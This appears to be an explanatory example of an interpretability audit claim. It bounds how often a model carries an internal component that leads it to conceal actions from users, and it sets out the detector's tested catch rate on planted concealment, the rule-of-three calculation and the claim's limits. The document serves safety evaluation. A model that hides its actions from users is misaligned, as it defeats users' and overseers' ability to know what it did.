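> The auditors examined one fixed version of the model, using a dictionary of 65,536 latents on the residual stream after layer 20. They looked for components that, when active, make the model more likely to conceal an action from the user, by at least 10 percentage points. They independently sampled 3.1 million conversations from ordinary use in October, all in English and at most 8,000 tokens long. The detector and the people who reviewed its alarms found no such component active. In separate tests, the same procedure caught 45 of 60 independently planted forms of concealment with effects at least this large. If it catches natural forms at least as reliably, such a component is active in at most 2 in a million conversations of this kind, with 95% confidence. The auditors did not examine other layers, how the model computes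 its attention patterns, or the dictionary's reconstruction error, which contains 12% of the variance at layer 20. The claim does not cover other languages, longer conversations, deliberate attempts to trigger concealment, or later versions of the model.

The frequency bound combines two uncertain quantities, so the auditors allow each a 2.5% chance of error, or 5% in total. Catching 45 of 60 planted forms gives a lower limit of about 62% on the procedure's detection rate, which they round down to 60%. The rule of three, adjusted for this detection rate and a 2.5% chance of error, then gives

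$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/0.025)}{0.6 \times 3{,}100{,}000} \approx \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000} .$$

If the model has a million conversations a day, the claim still allows such a component to be active in about two of them. A developer could decide whether that is acceptable by considering how much harm one concealed action could do and whether other safeguards would stop it.

The claim's least certain assumption is that natural forms of concealment are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the procedure catches only 6% of natural forms, the bound rises to about 20 in a million. The 12% residual affects the bound only through the detection rate, since the procedure may miss a component that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Reducing the residual would therefore strengthen the claim only if the procedure then caught more of the planted forms.
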